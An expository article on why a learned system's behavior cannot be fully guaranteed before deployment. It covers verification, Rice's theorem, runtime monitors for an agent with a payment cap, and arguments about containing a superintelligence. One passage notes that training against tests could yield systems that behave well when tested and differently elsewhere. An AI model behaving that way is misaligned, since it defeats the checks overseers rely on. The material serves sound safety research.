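# Limits on predicting the behavior of learned systems before deployment

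## What a guarantee before deployment would have to say

Predicting a learned system's behavior before deployment means establishing what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. Developers want such predictions when they decide whether to release a model, customers when they connect it to a bank account or patient records, and regulators when they decide what evidence of safety to demand. Older safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability threshold, but AI has no comparable standard yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review with advisers from over 30 countries, found that computer scientists cannot give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behavior.

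Some of the limits on predicting how learned systems will behave may disappear as the science matures. Others are mathematical, because learned systems are programs, and theorems about computation show that no general method can answer certain questions about programs. How much those theorems matter in practice depends on what a guarantee claims and which system it covers.

### Programs that nobody wrote

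A learned system is a program whose behavior comes mainly from numbers called weights, which are found through training, and not from rules that a person wrote. Most such systems today are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output is wrong. The largest models have billions or trillions of weights. People specify how such a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

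Source code is different. Reading it does not settle every question about a program (Rice's theorem rules that out), but from a line such as "if the total exceeds 500, refuse" a reader learns something about every run at once. Weights seldom allow this. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two tiny networks of identical shape side by side, each with two inputs, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. In the first network all the weights are 1, −1 or 0, and the output works out as

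max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms together equal x₂, whatever its sign, so the expression equals the larger of the two inputs. A patient reader can work this out from the weights alone.

The second network has only nine weights, with values like 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. Unlike the first, it does not compute the maximum of its two inputs, though it comes close for some pairs. It returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). But for (−5, −3), where the maximum is −3, all three hidden units output zero and the network returns its constant term, 0.07.

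Trained weights are hard to read. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts them with networks built by hand, in which every weight has a known function, and attributes much of the difficulty to symmetry, since a layer of H hidden units can be arranged in H! different orders and compute the same thing. Network size is probably a bigger obstacle than reordering. In the experiments of *Computation, not weight access* (2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra received the weights of small clinical prediction networks and had to recover relationships that the experimenters had planted in them. When the experimenters shuffled the hidden units of two networks and flipped half the signs, Astra still found the same relationships at nearly the same strength. Without tools, it succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, but at 3,457 weights it found a planted interaction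 in only one run of three. In the failed runs, it replied that it could not carry out the numerical sweep it had planned, so it had worked out the slope of the function around a single midpoint patient, aged 60.

Language models can nonetheless learn a lot from the weights of much larger networks. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) describes work by Takehi and colleagues at MIT in which Astra, without running anything, named the game that each of four networks played. It also named the language of the training text for three language models with 7.2 million weights each, given only their middle layers. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Astra could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, or prone to flatter its user. In Ahmed's own tests, which were exploratory and mostly single runs, Claude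 Opus 5.5 received the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. It did the local arithmetic correctly, then guessed at the meaning from famous datasets. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photos. A guarantee must cover unusual inputs, and recognizing the kind of task a network performs is not enough to know how it will treat them.

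### Two rules for an assistant

Deployed products contain more than a model. Many are now agents, which run a model in a loop where it calls tools, reads the results and acts again. One example is an assistant that can send payments and email on its owner's behalf, subject to two rules. It must never pay any one recipient more than a fixed amount in a day, say $500, and it must never email private information to a stranger, meaning anyone not on the owner's list of approved contacts. The example is slightly adapted from *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), which presents a theory of the gates that check an agent's actions before they take effect.

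Both rules are properties, meaning yes-or-no conditions on what a system does. A specification is a property written precisely enough for a machine to check, and the two rules differ in whether they can be written that precisely.

A program can enforce the payment cap by keeping a daily total for each recipient and checking, before each payment, that the new total would be at most $500. If someone has already received $300 that day, the program allows another $200 but not another $250. The check needs only arithmetic and a clock that the assistant cannot tamper with. It can still fail to capture what the owner intended, because a landlord with two bank accounts counts as two recipients and can collect $1,000 in a day without violating the specification.

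Half of the privacy rule is just as easy, since a program can look up an address in a list, but the other half depends on meaning. A filter will catch a card number typed in digits. It will have much more trouble with "the operation went well and she'll be off work until March", which discloses a medical matter if "she" is the owner's sister but nothing private if she is a character in a novel. Ray therefore leaves "contains private information" to a judge that misses some violations and raises some false alarms. Bollig observes that image recognition has the same problem, since anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a neural network to find them.

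Researchers who verify neural networks therefore work with properties that they can write down. The usual form is "for every input x, if P(x) holds, then Q holds of the network's output". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the field's oldest benchmark, a network that uses five measurements to advise an aircraft how to avoid another. If the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Here P is a set of intervals for the measurements, and Q is a constraint on the outputs. Another popular property is local robustness, which means that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a stated distance of a given input.

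Even P can be hard to define. A specification should cover only realistic inputs, since it matters little what an image classifier does with random static, but usually nobody has a precise definition of "realistic." Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the common workaround is to cover small regions around the training examples and hope that these approximate the other realistic inputs.

### What a verifier's approval is worth

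A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a specification and tries to prove that the system meets it. It can return "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if it never approves a system that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every system that meets it. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a verifier that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) mention a less trivial case in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A procedure that searches for a counterexample, and approves the system when it finds none, is complete but not sound. Treating a successful round of testing as a proof amounts to using this procedure.

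A guarantee requires a verifier to be sound, but not complete. A sound but incomplete verifier may fail to certify a good system because its bounds are too loose to confirm a property that is true. *FAME* (2026) calls this a "don't know" state.

Sound approval can also be worthless. If no input ever satisfies P, or if every output satisfies Q, then any program passes. For example, a proof that the assistant stays within its payment cap every February 30 would be valid but useless, because that date never occurs. *VerusEval* (2026) describes this problem in specifications of ordinary code.

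A guarantee would also have to specify which network the proof covers. Verifiers generally analyze an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, in double-precision arithmetic that rounds down, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier can be sound for the idealized network and unsound for the deployed one.

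### Three strengths of claim

The most ambitious guarantee is that a property holds for every input. It needs a specification, a sound verifier and a proof about the system as deployed. For an agent, it also needs a model of the world, because the agent's inputs include whatever comes back from the world, such as web pages, replies to its emails and error messages from the bank. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) therefore builds its guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The proof covers all inputs, but only relative to the world model. If the bank sometimes executes a payment twice after a lost connection and the world model omits this, the proof is still correct, but the bank could pay the landlord twice, for a total of $1,000.

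A more modest guarantee is that the property holds with a stated probability for inputs drawn from a stated source. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both kinds among the aims of research on guaranteed safety. Supporting this kind of guarantee requires enough cases sampled from the source, a reliable way to label each outcome, and some reason to think that real use will resemble the source. It can be applied to the privacy rule, since people can read a thousand of the assistant's emails and mark the ones that disclose private information, even though they disagree about borderline cases. The resemblance to real use is usually the weakest part, as the known gap between evaluations and real use suggests. For example, a random sample of last year's inbox may not represent the messages a fraudster would send.

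A guarantee would also have to specify whether its probability applies to each action or to a longer period, such as a year, because a small risk per action can add up to a large one. If each email is safe with probability 99.9%, and failures are independent, the chance that a thousand emails are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The remaining kind of guarantee is that a property holds as long as a monitor is running. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a running system and can block or replace its actions. The guarantee requires proof that the monitor's code is correct, that every relevant action passes through it, and that it has the facts it needs, such as the date and the running totals. It requires no proof about the model. This works very well for the payment cap, because a few lines of ordinary code keep the total under $500 whatever the model proposes and whoever has been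 writing to it. The guarantee ranks below a proof for every input, but for the cap the difference is small, apart from the condition that the monitor stays on.

A monitor works much less well for the privacy rule. It would have to judge meaning, so it would probably be a learned system itself, and the claim would again be only a probability. A monitor also does little to help predict behavior. The owner knows that no recipient will get more than $500 today, but not what the assistant will try to do or whether it will be of any use once the monitor has blocked the attempt. The cap doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a monitor that blocked every payment would also satisfy it.

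### Three things one might predict

People who ask what an AI system will do may mean quite different things. The narrowest question is what one system, with fixed weights, will do given one specific input. Anyone with access can find out by running the system in a test environment where actions such as payments have no real effect. This is harder when the system chooses its words partly at random, as many do, or when it is an agent whose fifth action depends on the replies to its first four. Whether anyone could get the answer noticeably faster than by running the system is a separate question.

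Most guarantees are about a system's behavior on all inputs, which can't be established just by running it. A 100-word email written from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10⁴⁰⁰ forms, which is too many to try, so evaluators have to either reason about many inputs together or check only a sample.

Behavior is hardest to predict when a system has not been trained yet, because there are no weights to run or analyze, only a plan for the data, the training method, and the amount of computation. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what behaviors will emerge when they train a new model, partly because the training objective captures only part of what they want. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word of a text when its developers want a product that gives accurate and helpful answers.

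This last object matters to ordinary customers as well as laboratories. Developers sometimes replace the model inside a product, and a proof about the old weights, or a failure rate measured on them, does not apply to the new ones. The guarantee provided by the monitor that enforces the payment cap still holds, because it never depended on the weights.

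## Why no program can check the behavior of every program

No verifier can take any program and any specification and always determine correctly, in finite time, whether the program meets the specification. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, even whether it will ever stop, and Alonzo Church independently reached the same result. Most questions about what programs do are at least as hard.

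### The halting problem

A program halts on an input if it finishes after a finite number of steps. A program that counts down from 10 and stops at zero halts, but one that counts up from 10 and stops at zero runs forever. The halting problem is to find a single procedure that correctly determines, in finite time, whether any given program halts on any given input. The setting is idealized because the programs may use unlimited time and memory.

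Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a compact version of the proof. Suppose that somebody has found such a procedure, D. Every program is a piece of text, so one can number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and write D(e, n) for D's answer about program e running on input n. Now build a program G that does the following with an input n:

1. Run D(n, n), to find out whether program n halts when its input is its own number.
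2. If the answer is "halts", loop forever.
3. If the answer is "doesn't halt", stop.

Suppose a program D could correctly determine, for every n and m, whether program number n halts on input m. We could then write a program G that runs D(n, n) on any input n, loops forever if D returns "halts", and stops if D returns "doesn't halt". G is a program too, so it has a number, g. On input g, G does the opposite of what D(g, g) predicts, so D is wrong about G and cannot exist. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table showing whether each program (row) halts on each input (column), G reverses the entry in row n and column n for every n, and therefore matches no row.

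The proof assumes that D is a program, but nothing about how D works. D could read the code, run it for a million years or query a very capable AI model, and it would still fail on G.

We can confirm that a program halts by running it until it stops, but no procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever. If one could, we could solve the halting problem, which is impossible, by alternating steps of the program with steps of the procedure. Eventually either the program would stop or the procedure would confirm that it never will.

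### From stopping to behaving

The same difficulty affects the payment cap. Suppose the assistant with the $500 limit writes small programs, and a verifier must approve each one before it runs. Any program M and input w can be put inside a larger program that runs M on w, with M cut off from the outside world, and then pays one recipient $10,000. If M searches for the solution to a puzzle, the larger program amounts to "solve this puzzle, then make the forbidden payment".

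The larger program breaks the cap exactly when M halts on w. So a verifier that could tell whether every program ever breaks the cap would solve the halting problem. To learn whether M halts on w, one would write the larger program and submit it to the verifier without running it. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction.

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the argument in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property, if the property meets two conditions:

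- It concerns behavior, so that two programs which compute the same outputs from the same inputs either both have it or both lack it.
- It is non-trivial, so that at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

The properties "returns the square of its input" and "returns the same value for every input" meet both conditions. "Contains the word 'pay'" fails the first condition because it concerns the program's text rather than its outputs, and a simple search can check it. "Halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps" also fails the first condition, since two programs can compute the same outputs at different speeds. We can check it by running the program for 1,000 steps.

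The proof is another reduction. Let Q be the property, and suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks Q. (If it has Q, the same argument works for "lacks Q", since a procedure that decides one decides the other.) Because Q is non-trivial, some program B has it. Given any M and w, we can write a program T that first runs M on w, ignores the result, and then runs B on T's own input. If M halts on w, T computes what B computes, so T has Q. If M doesn't halt on w, T loops forever on every input, so T lacks Q. A procedure that decided Q would therefore solve the halting problem. The proof needs the first condition because T and B have different texts, and only their shared behavior guarantees that they share the property.

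### What evidence can confirm

A weaker goal than deciding every case is a verifier that approves a program only when it has a certificate, meaning a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The verifier may search for a certificate with no time limit. Pérez-Acle asks how useful such a verifier would be to a gatekeeper who must judge an AI assistant's programs from their code, under three kinds of rule. The first requires that the program never perform a forbidden action, the second that it publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds, and the third that it eventually answer every request.

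| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same report for either secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program breaks a rule against ever taking some action, the number of steps it takes to do so is a certificate of the violation. Anyone can run the program for that many steps and see the action happen. Some safe programs have no comparable certificate of safety. Suppose payments are forbidden and a program must solve a puzzle before it makes one. A certificate that the program is safe would also certify that its puzzle-solving part never halts, and not every program that runs forever has such a certificate. Running it for a million steps without seeing a payment doesn't prove it safe, because the payment may come at the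 next step.

The confidentiality rule is much narrower than "never email private information to a stranger", since it requires only a comparison of two sequences of published values, not a judgment of meaning. It is still harder to check than the payment cap. A program that runs M on w and then publishes its secret is compliant exactly when M never halts, so certificates cannot cover all compliant programs. They cannot cover all leaks either. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once if the secret is 0, but runs M on w before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. This program leaks exactly when M never halts, because one report then contains a 0 and the other stays empty. An observer who sees an empty report cannot tell whether it will stay empty or the 0 is only delayed. Some leaks are easy to confirm, for example when the two reports open with different values.

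Eventual response, the rule that every request is eventually answered, cannot be checked in general for similar reasons. A program that ignores the request, runs M on w, and then answers breaks the rule exactly when M never halts, and no finite wait can reveal that. Compliance can't always be confirmed either. Suppose that on receiving request number n, a program runs M on w for n steps and answers only if M has not halted by then. This program answers every request exactly when M never halts, so observing any finite number of answers does not rule out a later request that is never answered.

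The common cause is that a certificate can establish only what a finite record of visible events settles for good. Pérez-Acle proves that this condition is exact and draws the practical lesson that evidence can confirm compliance with a rule such as "publish a signed statement before acting", because nothing the program does later can undo the publication. Even then, certificates miss some violations. Every rule about visible behavior either permits or forbids a program that runs forever and does nothing visible. In either case, certificates can never cover every program that gets the same verdict, because a program that has done nothing so far may be about to act.

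Even an ordinary-looking program can raise this problem. Pérez-Acle describes one, a few lines long and easy to follow, that checks whether each of the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on is the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and remains open, is that every even number above 2 is such a sum. The program therefore never opens the safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, and in the experiments the program passed every test, from 10 steps up to a million. The same kind of test caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million when it reached step 1,001.

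### How random programs behave

These theorems are about worst cases, and someone has to construct the programs that cause trouble. To find out how often such programs arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine whose instructions load, copy and compare numbers, jump, publish a value, return an answer or perform a forbidden action. The sample included 200,000 programs at each of 11 lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions.

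Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. Most of the unsafe ones committed a violation early, with the median first violation between the second and sixth steps at every length. A test of the first 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs at length 4, but the share it missed rose steadily with length and reached 30.2% at length 24. Testing 16 steps reduced the highest miss rate at any length to 2.9%, and testing 32 steps reduced it to 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

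For this population, a fairly short test was almost as good as a proof. Undecidable cases exist, but they rarely arise by chance. However, the counts leave out programs whose behavior nobody could establish. A program was labeled only if it halted, repeated an earlier state, or could be classified by some other sound argument. A program that violates the rule after an enormous delay is the kind that might meet none of these conditions.

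Longer tests did not help with every rule. The confidentiality test, which compares what the two runs have published so far, kept rejecting up to 0.37% of the compliant programs however long it ran. At 4,096 steps it wrongly rejected 5,434 programs. All of them published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one run was always ahead of the other.

The 1.6% and the success of the 128-step test are not estimates for AI systems, and Pérez-Acle warns against reading them that way. The programs were drawn uniformly from instruction sequences. Trained models come from a search through weights for behavior that scores well, and developers then discard or retrain the versions that fail their tests. This selection changes which unsafe systems remain. Among 10,000 random programs of length 24, roughly 160 would be unsafe, and about 48 of those would pass the 8-step test.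 The test cuts the unsafe share from 1.6% to about 0.5%, but the remaining unsafe programs all misbehave only after the eighth step. Training against a test could go beyond filtering and produce systems that behave well under test conditions and differently elsewhere.

The experiment also looked for the forbidden action on only one input, so it could miss a violation only if the violation happened too late. With a learned system, the bigger worry is usually an input that no tester tried. The payment assistant might break a rule within seconds of receiving one particular email, and watching it for longer on other emails would not reveal this.

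### An argument about superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known application of these results to AI. Alfonseca and colleagues define containing a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the brightest people, as having a control program that lets it act if and only if its action will not harm humans. Such a program would have to predict harm, and they show that no procedure can do so for every program and input. They use the computability reduction from the previous pages but replace the payment with an instruction that harms people, so the constructed program runs M on w and then harms humans. Pérez-Acle credits them with this construction.

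This result is a theorem about programs in general. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, that the state of the world it receives as input may contain any program, and that its language includes at least one operation that harms humans. Predicting the machine's behavior would then involve predicting the behavior of arbitrary programs, so they conclude that containment is impossible. They also consider avoiding the problem by allowing only programs of a restricted kind that verifiers can handle, but reject this because problems like epidemics and climate change require unrestricted machines.

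*The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, the institute of one of the co-authors, presented the work as showing that a superintelligent AI could not be controlled. Within weeks, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, published a reply. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes its application. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works for every program, but engineers care about particular programs. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras's theorem has a proof. On the extra assumption, CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that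 such an AI could still surpass people at every task they routinely face.

The reply is right about the logic, and the argument has two other weaknesses. One is its definition of containment, which requires a control program to be both sound, blocking every harmful action, and complete, allowing every harmless one. A guarantee needs only soundness, and the theorem doesn't cover a cautious control program that also blocks some harmless actions.

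A sound verifier, which may return "unknown", makes no false approvals, contrary to the claim that those who judge whether a machine is harmful must, in the best case, accept an error rate that is arbitrarily small but above zero. A verifier that must always give a verdict can achieve a small error rate only on average over some population of programs. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that used random choices and was right with probability at least 2/3 on every program could be converted into one that is always right, which the halting problem rules out.

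### From every program to this program

The theorems show that for every verifier there is some program it cannot check. They do not show that there is a single program that no verifier can check, let alone that a given AI system is such a program.

A construction by Pérez-Acle shows that a program can be safe even though a given verifier cannot approve it. For any sound verifier that relies on certificates, one can write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and act, so the verifier would have approved an unsafe program. A sound verifier never does this, so no such certificate exists. The program therefore searches forever and is safe, but the verifier cannot approve it. The program needs little code beyond the verifier's own. For four simple verifiers of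 64 to 409 characters, it added at most 949 characters.

But if the verifier is sound, the reasoning just given proves that this program is safe, so a second verifier that accepts this reasoning can approve the program. The second verifier can't approve some other safe program, but a third can. Whether a program can be verified therefore depends on the verifier as well as the program.

A question about one program and one specification is always decidable in the technical sense, because the answer is either "true" or "false", and a procedure that always prints the correct one decides it. We may still be unable to find out which answer is correct, because any fixed set of axioms leaves the behavior of some programs unsettled. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and misbehaves only if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the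 program is safe, but by Gödel's incompleteness theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms alone. A claim that a particular AI system resembles this program needs an argument about that system.

For most hard cases, no one knows whether a proof is impossible or just hasn't been found. One variant of the Goldbach program acts if it finds an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two numbers with an odd number of prime factors each. (Repeated factors count, so 8 = 2 × 2 × 2 qualifies.) In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved that every sufficiently large even number is such a sum, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. According to *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra proved it for all even numbers above 2 without that assumption in September 2026, and the proof passed a computer check. The variant program was always safe, but it had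 no certificate until that proof.

A certificate guarantees only the statement as written, which may differ from the one intended. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture that replaced exact equality with a subtraction in which negative results count as zero. The primes 3 and 3 then count as a solution for every even number from 6 upward, including 20. All six proof checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written was true.

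A system that can run any program can also be verifiable. The argument about superintelligence looks strongest for such a system, because no procedure can work out what it will do on every input. But a guarantee is about all inputs together, so it can sometimes be proved or refuted without predicting what the system does on each one. If the system can execute any payment instruction in its input, it violates a $500 cap on payments, as an input ordering a $10,000 payment shows. If it has no means of paying anyone, or if every payment passes through code that enforces the limit, it satisfies the cap whatever it computes. Alfonseca and colleagues' assumption depends as much on the harmful operation being available as on the ability to run any program, and a proof may be able to show that the operation is out of reach. This is much harder to show for harm than for payments over $500, since no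 single instruction corresponds to harm.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, using Rice's theorem and related results to argue that nobody can certify a genuinely general AI as safe in a lasting way. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a single fixed, finite system can be verified, though the computation may be infeasible, and focuses on systems that rewrite themselves. No algorithm can determine in general whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite, and the paper concludes that only systems whose behavior has stopped changing can have lasting certificates. The claim about algorithms is correct, but the conclusion has the same gap as the earlier arguments. A program could rewrite itself every night so that the new version prints one more digit of π, without ever including a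 payment instruction. Its behavior would change forever, yet a short proof by induction would show that it never pays anyone. This program is not a general intelligence, but it shows that a system can keep changing and still be certified, if someone can prove enough about the rule by which it changes.

Rice's theorem may not apply to a learned system, because it requires a class of programs rich enough to include "run M on w, then do B" for every M. A neural network of fixed size performs a fixed amount of computation on each input and always halts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the network's inputs have L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L of them, but the computation required grows far beyond what any computer can do. Melo and colleagues add that the guarantee of halting can disappear when a model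 runs in a loop, as an agent does, and returns if the loop has a fixed maximum number of steps. An agent that writes and runs its own code comes closest to the setting of the theorems, because it can submit any program. Even then, a time limit makes each program checkable in principle, though in the worst case checking a program takes about as much computation as running it.

So the undecidability results allow for proofs about particular AI systems but don't provide any. CSER is optimistic because engineers routinely predict what their programs will do and can write them to be easier to verify, though it grants that complex AI systems may still have unintended consequences. Engineers can do this because they chose the structure of the code. Anyone trying to prove something about a large network has to find structure that training happened to leave in the weights, or manage without any.

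## How hard the checking problem is for different kinds of neural network

A neural network of fixed size always halts, so checking it against a specification is possible in principle. But whether anyone can finish the check depends on the network's architecture, and most of all on whether the length of its inputs and the number of digits it stores are limited.

Computer scientists compare problems by how fast the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, which here is the network and its specification. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps for an input of size n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³, and a problem with such an algorithm counts as tractable. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP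 and is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This assumption, known as P ≠ NP, is unproven.

### One pass through a ReLU network

A feedforward network passes numbers through its layers once. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A specification gives a region of permitted inputs and a rule that their outputs must follow, so a single permitted input whose output breaks the rule refutes it. Deciding whether such an input exists for a feedforward ReLU network is NP-complete.

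The proof turns logical formulas into networks. The best-known NP-complete problem, satisfiability, asks whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or b) and (a or not b).

Each bracket is a clause, and its parts, such as "a" or "not b", are literals. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false, so that "not a" becomes 1 − a. Each clause becomes a hidden unit that computes ReLU(1 minus the sum of its literals). The three units are

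ReLU(1 − a − b), ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a).

A unit outputs 0 if at least one of its literals is true and 1 if all of them are false, so the sum of the units is the number of false clauses. When a = b = 1, the sum is 0, so the formula is satisfiable. Adding a fourth clause, (not a or not b), with the unit ReLU(a + b − 1), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because all four combinations of 0 and 1 then give a sum of 1.

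The network also accepts fractions, and a = b = ½ makes all four units output 0. To rule out such inputs, we add ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) to the output for each variable x. Between 0 and 1, this expression rises from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0, so it is zero only at the two ends. The input a = b = ½ now gives 1 instead of 0. The fix works only if the specification restricts inputs to the range from 0 to 1, because at x = 2 the expression equals −1 and could cancel out the contribution of a false clause.

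With the inputs confined, the output reaches 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A verifier that can prove or refute "the output is above 0 for all permitted inputs" can therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable. A formula with n variables and m clauses needs only m + 2n hidden units in one layer, so the translation is quick even for large formulas. Satisfiability is NP-complete for formulas with three literals per clause, though it is easy for those with two. A fast verifier that was both sound and complete would therefore solve every problem in NP fast. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even for networks with just one layer and simple specifications.

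The problem also belongs to NP, because if any input breaks the rule, then one with reasonably few digits does, and that input can serve as the certificate. This needs proof because inputs are real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Once we fix which hidden units are on and which output zero, the network becomes linear, so finding a bad input means solving a system of linear inequalities. If such a system has a solution, it has one with reasonably few digits. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) proved this bound, which an earlier argument had left unproved.

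Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) note in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that proving a network follows a rule on every input is coNP-complete. The class coNP contains the problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof, so any violation of the rule has one. Unless NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, some networks that follow the rule have no short proof that they do.

### What might make the problem easier

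The obvious algorithm tries every on/off pattern of the hidden units, and 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. If the network has few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. For a single hidden layer with n units and d inputs, listing the patterns that do occur takes roughly n^d steps. With 100 units and the aircraft benchmark's five inputs, that is about 10¹⁰ steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for trying every pattern. For images with hundreds of inputs, the saving disappears. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this kind of enumeration is essentially the best possible in the worst case, assuming that satisfiability takes exponential time. It also shows that approximating a network's maximum output is NP-hard, no matter how large a factor of error is allowed.

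Bournez, Cohen and Wurm prove that checking remains NP-complete even for narrow networks, in which no layer has more than four units. It takes polynomial time with one unit per layer, and its complexity with two is unknown.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that the checking problem remains hard after small random changes to a network's weights, so the hardness does not depend on exact coincidences among them. In the paper's model, an adversary picks a network with weights between −1 and 1, and every weight then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

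Soltanalian's networks also encode formulas, with four hidden units per clause. A network's highest output is one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together. It is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose m clauses can all be true together from formulas in which every assignment of true and false leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The highest outputs in the two cases differ by at least m/30, and the noise very rarely shifts an output by even half that much. With the 64 or more clauses that the proof uses, the chance that noise changes the correct answer is below 0.04%. So no sound and complete verifier has a polynomial average running time for every starting network, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems quickly.

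These results still concern the worst starting network, and Soltanalian says they don't show that typical trained networks are hard to check. NP-hardness also covers much less than Rice's theorem, which applies to every non-trivial property of behavior. For example, a single run is enough to find a network's output for one given input. Practical verifiers settle many cases and give up on others. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which giving up scores zero and a wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a right one earns.

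### Transformers that read texts of any length

Most language models are transformers. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its attention layers let each position use information from other positions. If texts can be any length, even a tiny transformer has infinitely many possible inputs.

*Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that, for transformers that answer yes or no to each text, deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem with an amount of memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer, and that the problem is as hard as any that can be solved with that much memory. A verifier faces this problem when it has to rule out that any possible message leads a model to approve a forbidden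 payment. No polynomial-time algorithm for the problem exists, whether or not P = NP, and this holds even for transformers that compute with integers of a fixed number of bits.

The checking problem is hard because a small transformer can reject everything except extremely long texts. In the simplest case, the text has to list the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a # after each. At every #, the transformer attends to the previous # and checks that the number has gone up by one. An accepted text must therefore contain 16 numbers, or 2ⁿ if each number has n bits.

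The full construction repeats the count many times and treats each count as one row of a grid. Each cell can attend to the most recent cell with the same number, which is its neighbor in the previous row. By comparing neighbors, the transformer can check that the text correctly records the run of a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each row records one step. The tape has at least 2ⁿ cells. If the machine counts in binary on the tape, from all zeros to all ones, it needs at least 2^(2ⁿ) steps, and the shortest text that the transformer accepts is at least that long. For n = 10 this is about 10³⁰⁸ tokens, although the size of the transformer grows only polynomially with n.

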